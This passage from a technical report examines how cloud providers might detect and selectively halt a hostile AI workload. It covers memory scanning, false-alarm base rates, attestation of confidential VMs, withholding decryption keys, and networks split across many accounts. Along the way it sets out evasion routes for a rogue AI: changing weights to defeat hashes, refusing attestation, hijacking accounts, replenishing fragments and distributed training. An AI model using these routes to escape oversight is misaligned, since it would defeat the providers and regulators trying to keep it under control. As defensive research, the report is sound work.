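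Stolen weights could provide stronger evidence. The company that lost them could calculate a hash of each file, a short code practically unique to its contents, and give the codes to cloud providers. A provider that found a matching file would know that the account held a copy of the stolen model, though the account might belong to the police or a researcher. To look for matches, the provider would have to examine customers' data, at least with an automated tool. Google already does something similar to find cryptocurrency miners.

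### Scanning a VM's memory

Intruders who break into cloud accounts often use them to mine cryptocurrency at the owner's expense. Google Cloud's *Protecting customers against cryptomining threats with VM Threat Detection* reported that 86 percent of the compromised machines in one of its studies were mining cryptocurrency. Google introduced a scanner to detect this mining in 2022, which it described as the first of its kind from a major provider.

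The scanner is part of the hypervisor, which can read a VM's memory while the VM keeps running. According to Google Cloud's current documentation, the scanner checks each VM as soon as the customer creates it and every 30 minutes after that. It hashes pieces of memory and compares the results with hashes from known mining programs. It also searches for patterns such as particular numbers that miners use in their calculations. When it finds a match, it tries to identify the process responsible and reports it to the customer.

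Scanning from the hypervisor requires no software inside the VM, so a malicious program has no scanner there to switch off, and the scan uses none of the VM's processor time. Another part of the service checks whether something has altered the core of the VM's operating system. A third part copies the VM's disk at least once a day and searches the copy for known malware. If a report names a single process, the customer may be able to stop it and leave the rest of the VM running.

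The scanner recognises known software, so a provider could add a hostile AI's program to its list only after somebody had obtained a copy and worked out what to look for. Even then, much of a hostile agent's software may be the same as other customers'. Finding stolen weights would be much stronger evidence than finding a popular open model, which would be almost meaningless because thousands of customers use it lawfully. But while a model runs on a GPU, its weights are mostly in the GPU's memory, and Google describes scanning the VM's memory, so the scan might miss them.

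The service also doesn't support VMs with Arm processors, and it finds fewer miners on Windows than on Linux. It can't scan the disks of customers who manage their own encryption keys. It can't read Confidential VMs at all, because the hardware encrypts their memory to keep the provider out, so the provider would need other proof of what software they run. Scans are 30 minutes apart, so a program that starts at a random moment runs for 15 minutes on average before the next scan.

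Customers also choose whether to have this protection. Google turns it on automatically for those with a premium security subscription, but they can turn it off. If a provider scanned every tenant for a hostile AI, it would be looking for evidence against its customers instead of protecting them from intruders. Some clouds may not be able to do this. AWS designed its servers so that even its most privileged staff cannot access customers' workloads. Google's service can check VMs on AWS for malware, but it does so by scanning their disks.

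### Why most alarms would be false

Even a very accurate detector will flag mostly innocent customers if hostile ones are rare. Suppose a provider has one million accounts, of which 200 are hostile, and its detector catches 95 percent of the hostile accounts and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the others. It will flag 190 hostile accounts and about 1,000 innocent ones.

| | Hostile accounts | Innocent accounts |
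|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 190 | about 1,000 |
| Not flagged | 10 | about 998,800 |

The detector classifies about 99.9 percent of all accounts correctly, yet only 190 of the 1,190 it flags (16 percent) are hostile. A detector that never flagged anyone would classify 99.98 percent correctly, so accuracy is a poor measure here. An error rate of 0.1 percent is also optimistic. Rahman and Tajdari measured 3.06 percent for the easier task of recognising training, and at that rate the provider would flag about 30,600 innocent accounts.

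With the earlier figures, a suspicion of about 3 percent justified pausing a workload for an hour, and 17.5 percent justified terminating it. At 16 percent, the provider could therefore pause the flagged accounts but should investigate further before terminating any. It should be more careful with a hosting platform such as Railway, for which the threshold was about 40 percent.

A stricter setting would produce fewer false alarms. Suppose the detector then caught 80 percent of hostile accounts and wrongly flagged 0.01 percent of the rest. It would flag 160 hostile accounts and about 100 innocent ones, so a flagged account would have a 62 percent chance of being hostile. But it would miss 40 hostile accounts instead of 10.

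The odds are much worse if the provider is looking for one particular AI, because most of the 200 hostile accounts might belong to spammers and miners. If a single account runs the AI, the original detector will probably flag it, along with about 1,000 innocent accounts. Each flagged account has roughly a 0.1 percent chance of being the one running the AI. Given the earlier figures, that is far too low to justify even pausing the account.

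A large enough threat could change that conclusion. If stopping the AI would prevent 10,000 units of harm instead of 100, the threshold for a pause falls to about 0.03 percent and, by this formula, pausing all 1,000 accounts is worthwhile, though that would no longer be a selective halt. The formula also treats each account separately. Pausing 1,000 at once could do more damage than 1,000 separate pauses combined, because some of the account owners depend on each other.

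Outside evidence is a better way to improve the odds, by narrowing the list of suspects. The detector was almost useless when the provider had a million suspects. Suppose, though, that a victim's records show that the attack came from one of 20 equally likely accounts. If the detector flags one of them, the chance that it is the hostile account rises from 5 percent to about 98 percent.

This calculation assumes that the 19 innocent accounts are no more likely than others to cause a false alarm, which may well be wrong. A company that scans the internet for security flaws, for example, could be on the list because its scans appear in the victim's records, and the same scans could trigger the detector. An engineer should find out why an account is on the list before treating an alarm as independent confirmation.

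### Customers suspended by mistake

Providers have been making decisions like these for years, mostly about fraud and cryptocurrency mining, and their mistakes show how false alarms cause outages.

On May 29, 2019, a small company called Raisup created ten VMs in quick succession at DigitalOcean, a cloud provider, and ran them at close to full capacity. An automated system mistakenly flagged this as cryptocurrency mining. It locked Raisup's account and switched off its machines 101 minutes after the company created the VMs. DigitalOcean explained in a review the following week that the system also checked payment history, which normally protected customers in good standing, but Raisup was using promotional or other account credit and had no clear payment history.

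Raisup replied within 13 minutes, but an employee took 12 hours to unlock the account. The employee forgot to mark the heavy processor use as approved, so the system locked the account again about three hours later. After another 29 hours, a different employee refused to restore access, citing a link to an older account that used the same login key. DigitalOcean reversed the decision the same day, after Raisup's complaints on Twitter had attracted attention. Raisup had been locked out for about 46 of the previous 49 hours.

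The detector was correct that the machines were very busy and that the customer had created them quickly, but neither fact established the reason. Human review then failed to correct the mistake. DigitalOcean noted that most people who appeal are abusing the service, which may lead reviewers to expect guilt. The shared login key probably looked like confirmation, although an honest customer can also have two accounts.

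Google had made a similar mistake a year earlier. On June 28, 2018, it shut off a system that monitored hundreds of wind turbines and dozens of solar plants in eight countries. The company that owned the system received emails about "potential suspicious activity" with no phone number. Google threatened to delete the project if the company didn't respond within three days. To get the system back, the company had to send photos of the account's payment card and the cardholder's ID. eWeek reports that the cardholder was the chief financial officer, who happened to be available, and Google restored the service about 20 minutes later.

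Google changed its rules within weeks, according to The Register's *Google Cloud Platform reins in bot-driven account suspensions* (2018). Its systems would no longer automatically suspend established customers who paid by invoice or other offline billing. Established customers who paid online would get five days' notice to fix the problem. For everyone else, a second person would review the case before suspending the account. Google also said it was changing who had the authority to suspend an account, and that the three-day deletion warning should have said 30 days.

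DigitalOcean considered similar changes. Two employees would have to review an appeal before refusing it for good, and give reasons. Its systems would no longer automatically switch off the machines of customers who had joined more than 90 days earlier. After an employee unlocked an account, automated systems would take no action against it for a set period, which would have prevented Raisup's second lock.

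These safeguards have not ended mistaken suspensions at Google. SSLMate, the certificate company described earlier, lost access three times in 2024 and 2025, and its founder wrote on agwa.name that Google never explained why. Google mistakenly suspended Railway in May 2026. Sharma (2026), in *A Google account ban just went viral*, reports that a developer lost an entire Google account in November 2026. Google called it "a mistake on our part" by systems meant to stop hijacking, and responded by letting more people recover suspended accounts through text messages.

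Google says on a help page that its algorithms mistake legitimate activity for abuse only in "extremely rare instances". That may be true as a share of all its customers. In the illustrative example, the detector wrongly flags only one in 1,000 innocent accounts, yet most of the accounts it flags are innocent.

### Acting on an uncertain alarm

Safeguards designed for fraud can be too slow for a hostile AI. Five days' notice makes sense for a suspicious payment, but an AI in a hijacked account could do a great deal in that time, and the warning might reach the intruder as well as the owner. An exemption for established customers is also vulnerable to hijacking, because the intruder takes over the account's good reputation.

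A provider could keep the second human reviewer and drop the long notice when there is evidence of an attack in progress. If each review takes 30 minutes, 100 trained people could check all 1,190 flagged accounts in about six hours. If they correctly cleared 95 percent of the innocent accounts and mistakenly cleared 5 percent of the hostile ones, about 180 hostile and 50 innocent accounts would remain. Each remaining account would have a 78 percent chance of being hostile, enough to justify termination under the earlier figures.

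Six hours may still be too long, so the reviewers should start with the accounts that could do the most harm. For those, the provider could block suspicious outgoing connections immediately and leave the rest of the service running while somebody checks. That would have spared the wind farms' operators most of their outage if only a few connections had looked suspicious. It would have helped Raisup less, because its alarm came from processor use, but the provider could have limited the processors' speed instead of switching off the machines.

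The provider should also suspend as little of the account as it can. Under its current rules, Google Cloud can suspend one project, one user's access to the cloud, or a billing account, which stops everything attached to that account. When the evidence points to one project, suspending the billing account would needlessly shut down the customer's other projects. Google keeps a suspended project for nine months before marking it for deletion, which leaves time for an appeal and preserves evidence if the suspicion was right.

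Google promises to answer appeals against its warnings within two business days, so a mistake made on a Friday evening might not be corrected until Tuesday. A customer who depends on the service can't wait that long. If a provider pauses workloads that have only a 16 percent chance of being hostile, it will usually be pausing innocent ones. It needs people on duty at all hours who can restore them, and a way for customers to reach those people without logging in to the locked account.

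## What can attestation show about a workload?

Google's memory scanner can't read a Confidential VM, so a provider needs another way to find out what runs inside one. The main candidate is attestation, which is signed, hardware-rooted evidence of which software a machine has loaded. Customers usually use it to check a cloud provider's machine before sending it secret data. A provider looking for a hostile AI would use it to check on the customer instead.

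### From measurement to decision

The basic measurement is a hash, a short code that can identify a program or a file of stolen weights. When a machine starts, a small program in read-only memory hashes the next program, the bootloader, before running it. The bootloader hashes the operating system's kernel before starting it, and the kernel can do the same for an application. Because each program is hashed before it runs, a malicious kernel cannot hide its own presence. Every later measurement depends on the first program, so manufacturers make it very hard to change.

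A protected key then signs the hashes. On AMD's server processors, a separate security processor on the chip does the signing, according to *Hardware VM Isolation in the Cloud*. Its key is unique to the chip and also depends on the firmware version, so a chip with old, flawed firmware cannot pass for an updated one. For GPUs, Nertney (2023) writes in *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* that NVIDIA burns a private key into each chip during manufacturing and then destroys all other copies. Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation* says that either a dedicated hardware module or a software imitation of a security chip signs the report, depending on the technology.

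The party requesting the evidence first sends the machine a random number, which the machine must include in the report it signs. Otherwise a hostile tenant could save a good report and present it later while running something else.

The usual terms for the people and machines involved in attestation come from *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (RFC 9334), an informational Internet Engineering Task Force document by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues. The machine under examination is the Attester, and a Verifier checks its evidence. To help the Verifier, an Endorser vouches for the hardware and a Reference Value Provider supplies the hashes that the right software should have. A Relying Party receives the result and decides what to do.

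Cohere, an AI company, uses this system for an encrypted service that runs its models for business customers. This is how the roles fall on servers with AMD processors, according to Cohere's *Remote Attestation*:

| Role | Who fills it | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | The VM and GPU that run the model | Produce signed hashes of the firmware, kernel, model-serving program and GPU driver |
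| Endorser | AMD and NVIDIA | Certify the keys in their chips |
| Reference Value Provider | Cohere and NVIDIA | Publish the expected hashes |
| Verifier | A Cohere program on the customer's own machine, helped by NVIDIA's attestation service | Checks the signatures and compares the hashes |
| Relying Party | The customer, through the same program | Sends data, or refuses to connect |

The evidence also contains an encryption key that the VM generated. The customer's program encrypts each question with that key, so only the VM that passed the check can read the question. On servers with Intel processors, an Intel service checks the evidence and issues a token valid for a few minutes.

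A cloud provider could make itself the Relying Party. Suppose a tenant answers requests with vLLM, the serving program mentioned earlier, which can run inside a confidential VM according to NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary*. The provider asks for evidence and compares the hashes in it with those of the official vLLM release. If they match, the provider learns that the VM loaded an unmodified copy. If they don't, the provider could halt the VM, but Birkholz and colleagues also mention giving such a system less access or flagging it for repair.

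### Stopping a machine that the provider cannot read

Attestation usually comes with confidential computing, which keeps the provider out of a workload's memory. AMD's SEV-SNP, one of the two main versions for ordinary processors, encrypts each VM's memory with a separate key that software cannot read, so a hypervisor reading that memory gets only encrypted data. The processor also keeps a table of the owner of each 4-kilobyte page of memory and blocks writes from anything other than the owner.

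Intel's TDX puts a small signed program, the TDX module, between the hypervisor and the confidential VMs. The hypervisor calls the module to create, run or delete a VM. Whenever the VM stops running, the module saves the processor's registers and clears them before returning control to the hypervisor.

NVIDIA's GPU mode extends this protection to AI chips. The GPU encrypts the data it exchanges with the VM and closes the management connections that could expose the tenant's data. It also disables its performance counters, which someone could use to infer what the tenant is doing. The provider can then see little more than basic information about the card's health. Classifiers like Rahman and Tajdari's might therefore lose some of their inputs, but a sensor clamped around the power cable would still work.

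AMD left the provider slightly more information by not trying to prevent "fingerprinting", in which the hypervisor works out what program a VM is running from its memory accesses and performance counters (AMD, 2020). The company reasoned that a customer's data is usually more sensitive than the name of its software. A provider searching for a hostile AI may care more about the software, although it would learn little from fingerprinting a common serving program.

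The provider can still stop the workload. AMD guarantees that the hypervisor can "terminate a guest at any time without the consent of that VM", and it does not promise the VM a minimum running time. Intel writes that protecting a VM from denial of service by the hypervisor is "not a security objective" of TDX. NVIDIA likewise excludes attacks in which the host disconnects a tenant's network or cuts power to the tenant's GPU.

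*Security Assessment of Intel TDX with Support for Live Migration* (Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues, 2026), a review by Google staff in collaboration with Intel, supports this reading of the design. It explains that availability is left out because the hypervisor can always withhold the processor time and memory that a VM needs. The arrangement also protects the provider, because any tenant could occupy a server indefinitely if the provider couldn't stop a confidential VM.

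A provider can therefore halt a confidential VM as selectively as an ordinary one, provided the AI hasn't taken over the hypervisor. But when the provider tears down a confidential VM or resets the GPU, the hardware destroys the memory keys, and nobody can recover the contents. Copying the memory beforehand doesn't help, because the copy is encrypted too. Pausing the VM preserves the keys, so a tenant who decides to cooperate can still open the memory to investigators.

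On Intel's processors, the provider may also be able to move a confidential VM to another server without decrypting it. Providers use this feature for maintenance, and the software in the VM does not detect the move, according to Swidowski and colleagues. A provider could move a suspect VM to an otherwise empty server, where cutting the power would affect no other tenant. Only one instance of a moved VM may run at a time, which prevents a saved copy from becoming a second hostile AI. However, the provider has to prepare for migration when it creates the VM. The feature moves the VM's own memory and processor state, so it might not work for a model whose weights are in a GPU.

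Researchers have broken some of these protections, often by using physical access to the server or control of its hypervisor. A cloud provider has both, so many of these flaws would expose a hostile tenant to the provider. The provider shouldn't count on this, since Intel has fixed the vulnerabilities that Google's reviewers found, and using a flaw to read one customer's memory would alarm the other customers. But AMD doesn't plan to block one attack that requires access to the motherboard, because its threat model excludes such attacks, according to AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*.

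A tenant who rents a VM would find it hard to forge an attestation report, but an AI company that runs its own data center has the physical access that many attacks require. A regulator should therefore trust that company's reports less than reports about tenants on somebody else's hardware. The provider can halt a VM even if the encryption fails.

### Withholding the key

Confidential VMs usually keep their files on an encrypted disk, which AMD recommends because its technology protects only data in use. When the VM starts, it has to get the disk's key from another server, which releases the key after checking the VM's attestation report. Whoever runs that server can stop a halted workload from restarting by withholding the key, even if the workload's disks and images are intact.

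The tenant often runs the key server, and when that tenant is hostile, it will release the key again. But AI companies increasingly have a reason to run key servers themselves, because they want customers to be able to use a model on outside hardware but not steal it. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes a process in which the customer receives the encrypted model, a program in the VM collects evidence from the processor and GPU, and a key service releases the decryption key only if the evidence passes.

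In Colgan and colleagues' scenario, the model's developer could not switch off the rogue agent. A developer with a key service could prevent new copies by refusing to give that firm another key, and could keep serving its other licensees. The cloud provider would still need to stop the running copies, because they would already have their keys.

This works only while the weights stay inside approved software. The AI can run without a key if the firm has saved a decrypted copy of the weights, or if the developer allowed the firm to run software that can export one. Publicly released models don't require a key at all.

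### What a matching hash leaves out

Attestation shows which software a machine loaded, but the same software can be used for different things. An unmodified copy of vLLM produces the same hashes whether its users ask for recipes or plan attacks, because their requests arrive after the program has started. An agent's goal may be a few sentences in such a request. Cohere says in its documentation that attestation proves which code is running, but that the code still has to be trustworthy.

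The hash also stays the same when an intruder takes over a program that has already loaded. NVIDIA says its design does not protect against vulnerabilities within applications. If a hostile AI hijacks an online shop's web server by sending it a malicious request, the server may still attest as an ordinary web server.

Another gap is that the first measurement of an AMD confidential VM typically covers only the VM's firmware, which the hypervisor supplied. Thousands of customers may use the same firmware, so its hash gives the provider almost no information about the workload. To learn that the tenant runs vLLM, the provider needs every later program to measure the next one correctly. On Intel's processors, code inside the VM adds these later measurements. If the tenant has loaded an unknown kernel, the provider has no reason to trust its measurements of the programs running on it.

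A hash can be used to identify only exact copies of a file. Suppose a hostile program has 20 settings that its operator can switch on or off without affecting what it does. If the settings are part of the measured file, the operator can produce more than a million versions of the program, each with a different hash. Changing one of a stolen model's billions of weights by a tiny amount would also give the file a new hash, while leaving the model's answers practically the same.

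The tenant can also refuse attestation. The VM itself requests the report from the hardware, so a hostile tenant can run software that never requests one. Most cloud workloads have no attestation today, so a refusal is weak evidence of anything. It would be stronger evidence if nearly all other tenants attested. *Hardware VM Isolation in the Cloud* predicts that confidential computing will probably become the default in the cloud, which would at least put the necessary hardware in place.

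### Forbidden lists and approved lists

A provider could use attestation to halt workloads that match a list of forbidden software, or to halt everything that isn't on a list of approved software. A forbidden list does little harm to other tenants, but a hostile tenant can evade it by slightly altering a program. An approved list is much harder to evade because an altered program no longer matches it, but the provider would also halt harmless programs that nobody has reviewed.

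To compare them, suppose that every account attests all its software at the earlier provider, where 200 of the one million accounts are hostile. Perhaps 30 of the hostile accounts run a known hostile program unaltered, and 50 security researchers keep the same program for study. Another 40 hostile accounts use only ordinary, approved software, as do 60 percent of innocent customers.

| | Hostile accounts halted | Innocent accounts halted | Hostile accounts missed |
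|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden list | 30 | 50 | 170 |
| Approved list | 160 | about 400,000 | 40 |

An account that the approved list flags has a 0.04 percent chance of being hostile, far below the 3 percent that justified an hour's pause. The chance is about 38 percent for an account that the forbidden list flags, but that list misses most of the hostile accounts.

The approved list would most burden customers who write their own software. A start-up that releases ten versions of its website a day would need ten approvals a day. University researchers change their programs even more casually, and a hosting platform such as Railway runs millions of programs written by other people. Customers on older machines that cannot produce the evidence would also fail. The rule would barely affect a company that uses a standard database from a large vendor, so the list would tend to favour large vendors.

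A security update changes a program's hash, so a customer who installs it before the list's maintainers have added the new hash would lose service. The maintainers also need some way to know what a hash stands for. Cohere publishes its source code so that anyone can rebuild it and get the same measurements, but a bank is unlikely to do that with its trading software.

Approved lists are much more practical on a cluster with one purpose. If an AI company has 1,000 servers that should all run the same serving software, it can write a short list and investigate any server that doesn't match. Like Kimpson's power measurements, this check could expose an AI that secretly starts a training program on those servers, but not an AI that uses the approved serving software for its own ends. It would avoid the statistical false alarms that power measurements produce.

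Errors in a list tend to affect many machines at once. If engineers install a new GPU driver on all 1,000 servers before adding its hash to the list, all 1,000 will fail the check. Nertney explains that NVIDIA's attestation service also rejects evidence when any certificate in the chain behind it has been withdrawn, so one mistaken withdrawal could make many healthy GPUs look suspect. The company should update the list first, try the driver on a few servers, and have a failed check alert an engineer before it halts anything.

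Birkholz and colleagues describe a more automatic arrangement, in which a timer in protected hardware restarts a device unless the timer regularly receives fresh, satisfactory attestation results. They present it as a defence against malicious software that prevents a device from rebooting to install updates. In a data center, such a timer could end a hostile workload even after the provider had lost contact with the server, as long as the server restarted with clean software.

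The timer would also restart innocent customers' servers whenever the Verifier failed. If results had to arrive every 10 minutes, an outage like Google's in June 2025 would restart every server that depended on the failed system. A four-hour limit would have prevented restarts during that outage, but it would also give a hostile AI up to four hours before a restart. On shared machines the provider would do better to investigate a missing result than to restart the server automatically.

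A compromise is to require approval only for larger rentals. Tenants could run any software on up to eight GPUs, but would have to attest approved software to rent more. This would exempt the start-up's website and the student's experiment, and would burden only the few customers who can run the largest models. It would not stop an agent that runs on a cheap VM and calls a model hosted elsewhere.

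### Proving one fact about a secret workload

A list of software gives only coarse information about an AI workload. A regulator might want more specific details, such as whether a model passed a safety test or what data its developer trained it on. Heim and colleagues thought confidential computing might eventually let customers prove such details without revealing their code or data.

In 2023, Yonadav Shavit proposed a related scheme for large training runs. AI chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights they were working on, and the developer would keep a record of the training. Inspectors could later check whether the record accounted for the snapshots. This could expose a developer who broke a rule about training, but the check would come too late for an emergency halt.

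With today's confidential VMs, a proof about a safety test could work like this:

1. An auditor writes a test program and publishes its source code and hash.
2. The customer runs the program in a confidential VM and gives it the secret weights.
3. The program hashes the weights, runs the test and produces a short statement containing that hash and the score.
4. The VM puts a hash of the statement into its attestation report, and the hardware signs the report.
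5. The auditor checks the report and learns the score, but never sees the weights.

AMD's report has room for this in a 512-bit field that the VM can fill with any data. Companies normally use the field for a hash of an encryption key.

The proof covers the weights that the customer chose to test. A dishonest customer could test a harmless model and then run a different one, so the serving program would also have to hash its weights when it loads them and include the hash in its own report. The auditor could then check that the two hashes match. A model that passed the test might still behave badly when an agent uses it for something the test didn't cover.

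Cohere already sells part of this commercially. Its encrypted service attaches an attestation certificate to every answer, so a customer's software can check which processor, GPU and programs produced the answer. Cohere designed this to reassure customers, but a cloud provider or regulator could ask for similar certificates.

The performance overhead seems modest. *Hardware VM Isolation in the Cloud* reports that SEV-SNP slowed one set of standard processor tests by about 4 percent and two others by about 2 percent. NVIDIA found minimal overhead when it ran the Qwen 3.5 model in confidential mode on its Blackwell GPUs. Writing good tests and maintaining the reference hashes would probably be more of a burden than the lost speed.

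A hostile tenant has no reason to volunteer a proof, so proofs would help mainly by clearing innocent customers. In the earlier example, a detector flagged 190 hostile accounts and about 1,000 innocent ones. If 500 of the innocent customers could quickly prove that their workloads were harmless, and no hostile tenant could, the chance that each remaining account was hostile would rise from 16 percent to 28 percent, above the example's 17.5 percent threshold for termination.

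The provider would have to choose carefully what to accept as proof. If running an unmodified copy of vLLM were enough, some hostile tenants would pass too. If 50 did, the provider would clear 50 hostile accounts it had already caught, and each remaining account would have a 22 percent chance of being hostile. The provider would also terminate 500 innocent customers, many of them only because they had no attestation to offer.

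## What if the workload is split across many accounts?

Even if a provider correctly identifies and halts a hostile account, the same workload may still be running in hundreds of others. Cryptocurrency miners have spread their work across accounts for years. Their best-documented campaign shows how large such a network can grow and how investigators can trace it.

### The PurpleUrchin campaign

In 2022 the security company Sysdig noticed suspicious behaviour in a container image, the packaged file from which a container starts, on the public library Docker Hub. *The Discovery of a Massive Cryptomining Operation Leveraging GitHub Actions* (Morin, 2022) describes how Sysdig's researchers traced the image to an operation they named PurpleUrchin. The operators mined cryptocurrency on free trial accounts at companies that run other people's software, leaving those companies to pay for the computing.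 The researchers found more than 30 accounts at GitHub, 2,000 at the hosting platform Heroku and 900 at Buddy, a service that builds and tests software.

*PurpleUrchin Bypasses CAPTCHA and Steals Cloud Platform Resources*, by Unit 42, the research team of another security company, Palo Alto Networks, reports that the network was far bigger than Sysdig had found. The operators created more than 130,000 accounts on several platforms, 100,723 of them at Heroku, and the team traced their activity back to August 2019. At the peak, in November 2022, they opened three to five GitHub accounts every minute. Sysdig had found only about 2 percent as many Heroku accounts, though some of the others may have been closed before its investigation or opened after it.

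Many of the accounts ran images from a single Docker Hub user and had names built from the same few words. Many of the miners also received their work from one relay server. Unit 42 obtained more than 250 gigabytes of data from the operators' containers, logs of the operators' logins, and the addresses of more than 40 cryptocurrency wallets. The researchers counted the accounts from this data, so they didn't have to detect each one separately.

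Morin estimates that the operators needed several thousand free accounts and about $103,000 worth of GitHub's computing to make $137. That is a few cents per account, so the campaign was worthwhile only because opening accounts cost almost nothing.

### Finding every account

Suppose a hostile AI is split into 200 fragments, each in its own account, and the provider has a 99 percent chance of finding each one. If the chances are independent, the provider finds all 200 with probability 0.99^200, or about 13 percent. On average it misses two. To have a 99 percent chance of finding them all, it would have to miss no more than about one fragment in 20,000.

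Two missed fragments may be enough to rebuild the network. If each fragment can open one new account per hour, the number of fragments doubles every hour, and two grow back to 200 in less than seven hours.

The PurpleUrchin investigations suggest that this calculation is too pessimistic, because finding one account helps investigators find others. Even if the provider had only a 1 percent chance of noticing any given fragment, its chance of noticing at least one of the 200 would be 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87 percent. If the account running that fragment shares a payment card, a login key or an unusual program with the other 199, the provider can find them by searching its records for the shared detail. Splitting the workload further then makes it easier to discover, since a single mistake in any account can expose the rest.

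In practice the links may cover only part of the network. The chance of finding every account then depends more on the number of unconnected groups than on the number of accounts. If the 200 accounts form ten groups with no links between them, and the provider has a 99 percent chance of finding each group, it has about a 90 percent chance of finding all ten.

Links can also lead to innocent customers, as the shared login key did in Raisup's case. Everyone in a university may share an internet address, and thousands of companies may use the same public container image. A provider should look for combinations of links. Suppose that, out of a million innocent accounts, 2,000 use the same range of addresses as the hostile network and 500 run the same program. Halting everyone with either link would harm up to 2,500 innocent customers. If the two links are unrelated, only about one innocent customer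 would have both. The links would be related if, say, a software company gave all its clients the same program and internet connection. The provider should check for such an explanation before it halts anyone.

The provider also has to decide when to act. Halting the first account immediately may warn the operator, or the AI itself, while the provider is still tracing the others. Waiting lets the provider halt all the accounts at once but allows more harm. If searching its own records takes ten minutes, waiting is probably worthwhile unless an attack is already under way. Waiting several days for another company to answer a request is much harder to justify.

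### Replacing lost accounts

A network that keeps opening accounts can survive even if the provider eventually finds every one. The number of accounts open at any time is the rate at which new ones open multiplied by how long each lasts. If the network opened four accounts per minute, roughly PurpleUrchin's peak rate at GitHub, and each lasted a day, it would have 4 × 1,440 = 5,760 accounts open at once.

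Removing accounts faster reduces this number in proportion. Each account also spends a larger share of its time before removal starting up. The table below assumes that a fragment needs ten minutes to load its software before it can do anything useful.

| Time until removal | Open accounts | Accounts doing useful work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 5,760 | 5,720 |
| 1 hour | 240 | 200 |
| 15 minutes | 60 | 20 |
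| 10 minutes | 40 | 0 |

Removing accounts faster can make them useless, even though some will always be open, because each one can be removed before the workload on it starts. This works well against an AI model, which takes a while to copy and load. A small agent program might start in seconds, so the provider would have to remove its account almost at once.

Another way to stop the network is to block something that all the fragments need. PurpleUrchin's miners got their work from the relay server, so a platform that blocked connections to that server could have idled many of them without halting any accounts. Few honest customers would have had reason to contact it. The operators could have set up another relay, but would then have had to redirect their miners to it. A provider could use the same approach against AI agents that receive instructions from a common server, although agents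 that plan for themselves may not need one.

### Which AI workloads split well?

Mining is unusually easy to divide, because each miner needs little memory and can work without the others. Running a large AI model takes much more memory. Suppose a model has a trillion weights, each stored in 4 bits, or half a byte. The weights alone take up 500 gigabytes. A common AI chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so one working copy needs at least seven chips, and in practice a whole eight-chip server. A model ten times larger would need 5 terabytes and several servers.

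This memory requirement limits how small the fragments can be, so the operator can't spread such a model over thousands of free trial accounts with a few gigabytes each. Every copy has to be in an account that can rent a large, expensive machine, and providers have far fewer of those accounts to watch. Copying the weights to a new server also takes almost seven minutes at 10 gigabits per second. Small models need much less memory. One with 8 billion parameters needs only 4 gigabytes at the same precision and can run on an ordinary laptop.

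An operator could get below the floor by dividing one copy among several accounts, but the result would be slow and fragile. If ten accounts each hold a tenth of the model, every token must pass through all ten machines in turn. If each transfer takes 20 milliseconds, that adds 200 milliseconds per token, and a 500-token answer that took 20 seconds on one server would take two minutes. The copy also stops if the provider removes any of the ten accounts. If each has a 5 percent chance of removal on a given day, the copy has only a 60 percent chance of lasting the day.

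Complete copies are much easier to split across accounts, because each can answer requests without communicating with the others. Heim and Egan (2023), in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, note that an operator can spread copies over several data centers and needs fast connections only among the chips that run each copy. They add that a customer who wanted more than 512 AI chips in 2023 usually had to negotiate with the provider. A hundred copies of the trillion-parameter model would need 800 chips. A single account requesting them all would attract attention, but a hundred accounts renting one server each might not.

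Training is harder to split, because the chips have to combine their results after every step. In 2023 Heim and Egan wrote that large training runs need one tightly connected cluster. Newer methods have weakened that requirement. With DiLoCo, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, each site trains by itself for hundreds of steps before the sites combine their results.

Exchanging results less often can save a lot of time. A model with 10 billion parameters takes up 20 gigabytes at two bytes each, and sending that over a 1-gigabit-per-second connection takes 160 seconds. If a training step takes 20 seconds, exchanging results after every step makes training take nine times as long. Exchanging them after every 100 steps adds only 8 percent to the training time, although the model may learn somewhat less from each step.

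In 2024, Prime Intellect used a method of this kind to train INTELLECT-1, a model of that size, on up to 14 servers at once across three continents. Thirty independent suppliers provided machines, which joined and left during the run. A hostile operator could presumably keep training while providers removed some of its accounts. But this run used less than a thousandth of the former US reporting threshold of 10^26 operations, so it is weak evidence that someone could hide the training of a leading model.

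Heim and colleagues argued in 2024 that the amount of computing needed to train a new model would make splitting the work difficult. A new generation of models usually needs about ten times as much computing as the last. If the reporting threshold is just above what the current generation needs, a developer training the next one would need more than ten providers to stay below the threshold at each, and few companies have enough chips to be useful. The argument doesn't apply to running a hostile AI that is already trained.

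### Agents that call a commercial model

Agents that call a commercial model don't have to hold the model in their own memory, so thousands of them could run on cheap VMs, each in its own account. But they all depend on the AI company, which can see their requests.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) shows how an AI company might detect such a network. Anthropic found that three Chinese AI companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy the abilities of its Claude models, collecting more than 16 million answers to train their own models. Each account received fewer than 700 answers on average, which is not unusual for a business customer.

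The accounts were suspicious mainly as a group. Hundreds of them sent variations of the same request, tens of thousands of times in all. Some shared payment methods and coordinated the timing of their requests. Anthropic also compared internet addresses and technical details of the requests, and in some cases other companies had noticed the same people on their own platforms. Anthropic traced some accounts to individual researchers and discovered one campaign while it was still running, before the company responsible had released the model it was training.

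Closing accounts was less effective because the companies bought access through resellers, whose networks replaced each banned account with a new one. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying with requests from unrelated customers. Halting such a network would also cut off those customers, some of whom may not know how the reseller obtained its access.

A hostile agent would be harder to recognise if its copies did different jobs instead of repeating one narrow task. Even if the AI company recognised the copies and revoked their keys, they might switch to another model. If they had to run that model themselves, they would again need a minimum amount of memory.

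### When the accounts belong to victims

The halt becomes much less selective if some of the 200 fragments are in hijacked accounts. If 50 of them are, and the other 150 are in accounts the operator opened, halting all 200 would also interrupt the services of 50 innocent tenants.

On the earlier scale, stopping the AI prevents 100 units of harm, and an hour's pause does 2 units of harm to an innocent tenant. If the AI's harm is spread evenly over the 200 fragments, pausing one hijacked account prevents only half a unit, so it seems better to leave that account alone. But if the provider leaves all 50 hijacked accounts running, the fragments in them can rebuild the network, and halting the other 150 will have achieved little. Pausing all 50 does 100 units of harm to their tenants, as much as the halt can prevent.

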